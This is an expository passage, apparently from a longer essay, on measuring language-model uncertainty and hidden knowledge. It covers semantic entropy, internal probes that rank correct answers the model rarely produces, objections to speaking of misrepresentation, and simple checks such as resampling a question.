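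Farquhar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could predict wrong answers, using ten samples per question. They measured AUC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the average AUC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over separate texts. A version of semantic entropy that only counts the samples in each meaning group, and so needs no token probabilities, performed about as well.

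Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found an AUC of only 0.58. Probes of the model's internal states reached 0.77 to 0.92. The semantic entropy test used five samples per question, at a temperature of 0.7 with nucleus sampling, which may have hidden some disagreement among the model's answers.

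*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch some consistent errors, because a model may give a low probability to an answer that it always repeats. But if nearly all samples drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities share a meaning, that meaning must have nearly all the probability. Low token probabilities would then mostly reflect how many ways the answer can be phrased, so they could be at most an indirect sign of error.

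### Answers lost before decoding

In the cases so far, the model's probabilities showed a disagreement that the chosen text left out. A model's internal states can also seem to favor a correct answer that the model would almost never produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*.

They measure knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one:

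K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

Knowledge is external if the scores come from the model's token probabilities, and internal if they use intermediate states of the network. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

The experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each gave one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another language model marked the answers right or wrong. The researchers added the reference answer to the list if it was missing. They tested three external scores: string probability, string probability adjusted for length, and P(True), which is the probability of the token "True" when the model judges a proposed answer. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on separate questions.

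One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. These were Gemma's scores:

| Answer | Correct | String probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
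| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. String probability ranks three of them correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight, so K is 0.375, 0.625 and 1 respectively. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples. Perfect knowledge in this sense means a perfect ranking, which doesn't require much certainty. The probe scored its top answer below 0.5, and a random ranking would put both correct answers first one time in 15.

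The overall results are stronger evidence. The probe ranked answers better than every external score did, for all three models and all four kinds of question. It beat the best external score by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 samples contained it. This fell to 7.2% when the correct answer also had to have a string probability below 0.01. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 samples about 5% of the time, so its absence suggests that it is extremely rare, not that the model could never produce it.

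The probe is unlikely to have learned merely to recognise probable answers. Its training could have taught it to do so, because the correct examples were greedy answers and the wrong examples were sampled at a high temperature. But then it should have ranked the never-sampled answers low.

Choosing among the samples more carefully recovers little of this knowledge. Accuracy on the questions was 21.2% with greedy search, 22.0% with a majority vote over the samples, and 22.3% with the most probable sample. Choosing by the probe's score raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the pool, accuracy with the same probe rose to 32.0%.

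In these cases the loss occurs before decoding, when the network turns its internal states into token probabilities. Greedy and beam search favor probable text, so they miss the correct answer, which has a low probability. MBR decoding chooses the sample that agrees most with the others, but none of the samples contain the correct answer. A very high temperature might eventually produce it, but along with a great many wrong ones. The models had at most 9 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much knowledge stays hidden in larger models or in models that reason first.

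### Objections to speaking of misrepresentation

A reply can misrepresent a model even if the model has no beliefs, which answers Aboulalaâ's objection that next-token probabilities are predictions about text, not beliefs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. By that standard, a confident reply is misleading if most other runs contradict it, which anyone can check by repeating the question.

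This meaning is narrower than the ordinary one. A person at the bridge will take "I'm confident that it's safe" as a claim about the bridge. A model that makes the same mistake every time could use the phrase faithfully and still send people onto a cracked bridge. Yona, Geva and Matias accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can reduce.

A different objection to hidden knowledge is that a probe may find information the model doesn't use. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe which labels single answers as true or false might only be detecting uncertainty, since a model's internal state can reflect doubt about an answer without containing the right one. Ranking many answers to the same question reduces that problem, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes. Only an intervention could show that, and when Ma and Rui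 intervened on rhymes, they found only one model that relied on the information they could read from its internal state.

Researchers also disagree about how much a better probe could find. Yona, Geva and Matias doubt that a single internal signal separates truth from error for every obscure fact, partly because probes often fail on new kinds of question. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on internal states got worse when the test questions differed from its training questions. More optimistic researchers reply that models benefit from representing truth and that current methods may be too crude to extract it. The probe in *Inside-Out* gives them some support, but it was trained and tested on the same four kinds of question.

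The most radical objection is that a model expresses nothing until a decoder picks a token, so decoding has no earlier message to distort. Gani and colleagues' results give this some support. They measured confidence in the same reasoning texts in three ways, and the measures disagreed. Decisive wording had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence based on resampling. The researchers suggest that models may have no single signal of uncertainty that wording could reflect.

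This objection is a good reason not to imagine that the network contains a finished sentence before decoding, but a sample can still mislead. If a jar holds 60 red balls and 40 white ones, someone who draws a white ball and says that all the balls are white is wrong about the jar. Similarly, "Yes, it is" can give a false impression of the other replies the model could have produced, even if it intended none of them. The objection is harder to answer for hidden knowledge, because the missing replies have almost no probability.

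### What a reader can check

The simplest check is to ask the same question several times, each in a new conversation so that earlier replies can't influence later ones. On the bridge question, three sampled replies would all give the same verdict 28% of the time, five would do so 9% of the time, and ten less than 1% of the time. But agreement doesn't prove that the model is nearly certain, because a verdict that appears in 74% of runs has about a 5% chance of appearing ten times in a row. Repeating a question at temperature 0 reveals little, since the decoder makes the same choice each time unless rounding differences change it.

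The next step is to compare the replies by meaning, which requires deciding which differences matter. Long replies are easier to check one claim at a time. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims whose new answers varied widely in meaning were more likely to be false.

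Some services also show token probabilities. The most useful are those at the forking token, where different tokens lead to different answers, such as "Yes" in "Yes, it is". It helps to add up the probabilities of alternatives that mean the same thing, such as "No" and "Not".

None of these checks can reveal an error the model makes every time or an answer it almost never produces. Asking the model to judge a list of possible answers may help, since P(True) ranked answers better than string probability did. But Gemma gave "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" the same score of 0.980, so a reader would still have to look up who made the bus.
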